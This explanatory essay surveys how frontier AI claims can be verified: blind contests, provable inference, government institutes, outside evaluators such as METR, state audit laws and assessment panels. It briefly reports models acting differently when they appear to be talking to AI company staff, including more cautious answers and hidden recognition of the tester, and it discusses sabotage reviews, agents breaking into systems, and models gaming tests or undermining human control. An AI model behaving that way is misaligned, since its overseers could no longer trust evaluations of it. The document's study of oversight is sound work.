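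AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 CASP contest for predicting protein structures, where the assessors knew it only as group 427. The scores were so high that the organisers wondered about cheating, and the assessor Andrei Lupas set an extra test, a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to solve for ten years. His team solved it in half an hour using the group's prediction. The contest took about six months from the first sequences to the results, and afterwards few specialists doubted that AlphaFold could predict protein structures accurately. They still argued about whether it had "solved" protein folding, since it predicts the final shape but doesn't explain how a protein folds into it.

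DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's code until July 2021. The contest had therefore settled what the system could do while nobody outside the company could use it, as is the case with unreleased AI models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does something similar for face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates. Testing has been continuous since 2017, so a company with a new version doesn't have to wait two years. NIST found that the best programs failed in 4% of searches of a large photo collection in 2014 and in 0.2% in 2018. In 2019 it tested 189 programs and found that many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Companies had been able to find fault with smaller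 academic studies of such bias, but a test of nearly the whole industry on millions of photographs was much harder to dismiss.

NIST's face recognition tests have two weaknesses that tests of frontier AI would share. Developers may submit a prototype that they don't sell, as Meta did with an experimental version of Llama on LMArena. They can also choose not to take part. Amazon, whose face recognition service was at the centre of the argument about bias, did not take part in the 2019 study and had maintained that its cloud service didn't suit the test.

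### What a blind contest for AI would need

Frontier models are cloud services too, and no company would submit one to NIST as a file. If the contest's questions went to the company's own servers instead, the company could see them, which is roughly why the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5. The organisers could either use a new set of questions each time, as CASP does, or run the models inside a secure facility that neither side could copy from. Using new questions seems more practical, and there is a steady supply of them because software maintainers fix bugs before announcing them and scientists finish experiments months before publishing.

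Organisers would also have to fix the model's version, tools and budget, and publish all three with the score. Most of the confusion over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from not doing this. Entrants should agree to publication before they see their results, or most of the published scores will come from companies that did well.

Open-ended work needs human judges, and hiding who wrote each piece would help most here, because people mark work down when they think a machine wrote it. Organisers could pair each AI report with one by a professional and ask judges to choose the better. If the two were equally good, the AI would win 59 or more of 100 pairs only about 4% of the time. If judges preferred the AI's work 65% of the time, it would win at least 59 pairs in about nine out of ten such contests. With only 20 pairs, a similarly strict threshold would miss that preference more than half the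 time.

Keeping the judges blind is hard. About nine in ten of the Chinese students in the experiment on argumentative writing could guess which passage was the chatbot's. An editor could rewrite both texts in the same house style, but this might also remove some of what makes one better. A contest can also only cover tasks short enough for a professional to repeat, and paying professionals to do so gets expensive as models take on work that lasts a week.

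### Proving which model answered

Many of the disputes about restricted models were about which model had been tested. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and Opus 4.8 quietly answered some questions testers sent to Fable 5. Users of an online model can't see which model produced a reply, and the quality of the reply is a poor guide.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model generated a reply. The provider first publishes a short fingerprint, called a commitment, that matches only one exact set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For any reply, the provider can then produce a cryptographic proof that the reply came from the model with that fingerprint. The user checks the proof on an ordinary processor and learns nothing about the weights.

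Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model that anyone can download. Razzaq (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers around 16 million requests. One high-end graphics processor can then prove about 110 tokens per second. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving a reply takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as generating it, and a request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text.

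An agent that works for hours far exceeds that limit. Even without the limit, and with a model no bigger than Maverick, one processor would need about 21 months to prove the authorship of the six billion tokens behind Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Checking a sample would take much less computation. FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply, so an auditor could pick past replies at random and ask the provider to prove them. If a provider had secretly substituted another model in 5% of cases, 100 random checks would have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of exposing at least one substitution. Proving one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to the provider's computing costs. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which replies the auditor will choose.

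Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that outside evaluators, like users, can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company sells. If an evaluator published the fingerprint of the model it had tested, customers could check theirs against it. Pogorelec also notes that although Anthropic's team proved the method sound in Lean, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

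FlashProve can prove which model wrote a reply, but not that the reply is any good. It also can't show whether the model succeeded on the first attempt or the thousandth, because a company could prove the authorship of its best reply and delete the others.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models that the public can't use and publishes some of the results. Developers supply the models voluntarily, often before release, and no law obliges them to cooperate. The institute can use classified knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons that a private tester would not have. It published its tests of Mythos Preview while nearly everyone else was still basing their arguments on Anthropic's announcement.

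In September 2025 its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. That finding suited the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST and promotes American AI abroad. But anyone who doubted it could download DeepSeek's models and repeat many of the tests, which isn't possible with the best American models.

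Since then the US government has learned more about frontier models while telling the public less about them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

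Officials may have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but when they keep the whole framework secret, the public learns very little about a model from a government decision to hold it back. When export controls took Fable 5 offline in June, people could read this as proof of danger or as politics. The public was in much the same position during the missile gap, when only people with clearance could see the evidence.

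### Outside evaluators and their terms

Private evaluators can see a company's internal evidence if the company lets them. What readers can learn from the result depends on the terms of the arrangement, which METR now publishes with its reports.

METR relies on donations. It has accepted none from AI companies and refuses them from employees of frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its funders, so agreement between the two is not entirely independent confirmation.

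The terms on publication varied a good deal during 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies could not veto the text. But METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which many readers would most like to see.

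*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR did in October, had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part. METR's November assessment of research speed had newer terms that were better on paper, yet it lost most of its key evidence. This is probably because the November team had seen data that could help a competitor, whereas the October review used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Better access may therefore make a report's conclusion better founded but harder for readers to check.

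Access has improved. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team was given company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

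A company's model may also behave differently with testers than with other users. In August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models adapted their behaviour to the person they seemed to be talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give AI company staff more cautious answers and to reason for longer. Testers find the effect harder to spot in newer models, which don't mention in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older models sometimes did.

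Evaluators sometimes rely on evidence from public use too. In February, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its assigned work, and METR published its review about a month later. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been on sale for weeks without major incidents. Evaluators can't get this evidence for a model that is used only inside the company.

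### Audits and reporting laws

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but American states have begun to change that. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, with yearly audits starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

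None of these laws requires a company to prove its marketing claims about what its model can do. Reports of serious incidents may still provide evidence about capability. If an agent breaks into a system it wasn't supposed to touch, for example, that settles whether it can. In California, though, the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymous summaries once a year.

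California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This rule applies more clearly to a company that hides a dangerous ability than to one that exaggerates a useful one. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions. It must also keep the full text for five years, so a court or an investigator could later check whether the developer's reasons for a redaction were true.

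Annual audits are slow for this field, because at METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold between audits. Krywko also notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Unless someone writes one before 2028, two auditors of the same company in Illinois could check quite different things.

### Assessment panels

Climate science has an international panel that states what researchers agree on, and AI now has two bodies that try to do this. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the final text. They review published research and do no testing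 of their own.

The report came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The first edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced o3's results, which were so much better than earlier models' that Bengio added a note about them at the front. The second edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates, two of them in late 2025.

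The United Nations has been slower. Member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, settled its rules in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel is supposed to produce an annual summary report. It covers the whole world, which matters for legitimacy, but it has no power to inspect the companies that build frontier AI. Most of them are in the United States, which voted against the panel's appointments.

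A panel is suited to stating which older questions are settled, but not to deciding whether a model released last week can do what its maker says. Journalists who want to avoid false balance could cite the panel's list of settled questions, which would go out of date more slowly than a list of the best scores.

### How the institutions compare

| Institution | Claims it can settle | Usual speed | Evidence the public gets | Independence from the developer |
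|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | That a proof is correct, or that software has a stated property | Hours to weeks once someone has written the proof | All of it | Complete |
| Blind contests | How well systems do a defined task | About six months for CASP, less for continuous testing | Scores and methods, and often the questions afterwards | High, but developers can stay away |
| Proof of which model answered | Identity of the model behind a reply | Minutes for a short reply | The proof, but not the weights | High once the developer commits |
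| Government institutes | Dangerous abilities under test conditions | Weeks | Selected results in Britain, very little from the US framework | From the developer, yes, but not from politics |
| Outside evaluators | Claims about internal data and unreleased models | One to three months | Conclusions and whatever the company doesn't redact | Financial, but they need the company's cooperation |
| State audits and reports | Whether a company followed its rules, and that an incident happened | Days for incidents, a year for audits | Safety frameworks and summaries | Depends on who pays and picks the auditor |
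| Assessment panels | What experts agree on | A year or more | Sources and reasoning | High |

The institutions that publish the most evidence settle the narrowest claims. Questions that matter more to most people, such as how quickly AI is improving inside a company, depend on institutions whose findings readers must partly take on trust.

### Objections

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to grow loyal to the companies they audit. They "go to staff drinks nights on Friday night and they enjoy it", he told Krywko, and soon find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors mostly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to give auditors that access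 while keeping them at a distance from staff. Changing the team every few months would help, as would having a second evaluator redo part of the work. METR's blunt statement about Anthropic's redactions suggests that its team was still independent after eleven weeks.

A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle to audits than cost. METR's study of Anthropic examined one of the most disputed questions in the industry, and it took roughly half a year of one person's work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and anyone qualified for those roles could probably earn far more at the company. Legislators who require audits will also have to pay to train auditors, or the same few organisations will do all the work.

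Each outsider with access adds another way for a dangerous model or its secrets to leak. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. No procedure removes the risk of a leak, but hundreds of employees already have the same access, so six more people add little risk. Publishing dangerous details is a separate risk, which an institute can avoid by releasing scores without the exploits behind them, or by publishing a hash of the details now and the details themselves after repairs.

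The dispute over trade secrets is the hardest to resolve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators could publish their findings while the company kept the right to redact proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving that right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since companies would show evaluators much less if they couldn't redact anything. Edwards makes the better point that someone has to decide whether a redaction protects trade secrets or merely suits the company, and at present the company decides.

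A referee, such as a retired judge or a second evaluator, could read the unredacted report and certify that each redaction fits the agreed grounds. Redactions could also expire. The details of how Anthropic sped up its research in 2026 may be worth a lot to a competitor this winter, but probably not in 2029. A company that knew its redactions would become public would also have a reason to make only honest ones. Late disclosure wouldn't help anyone who had to decide something now, but it would give readers a record by which to judge the next reports from the company and the evaluator.

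### Claims that no institution can settle

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate with that set-up is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 300. But the next tester may get a higher rate with a better prompt. A ruling that a model "cannot" do something will therefore always be provisional, though institutions can usefully report how hard they tried to get the model to succeed.

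Measuring how much AI has sped up a company's research is nearly as difficult, because it depends on what would have happened without AI. A company could find out by making randomly chosen teams work without AI for a few months. But METR has already found it hard to recruit developers who would give up AI for single tasks, and no laboratory competing with others is likely to slow down half its staff to measure this. Evaluators will probably have to keep estimating the speedup from indirect evidence, with wide ranges.

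An institution can record forecasts and score them once their dates arrive, but it can't tell the public today whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right about 2029.

Researchers also lack a reliable way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control if they had the chance. Cotra thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" here, both for that reason and because training may simply have taught the systems to do well on the tests. An auditor could certify that a company ran every test it promised and still not know what the results mean.
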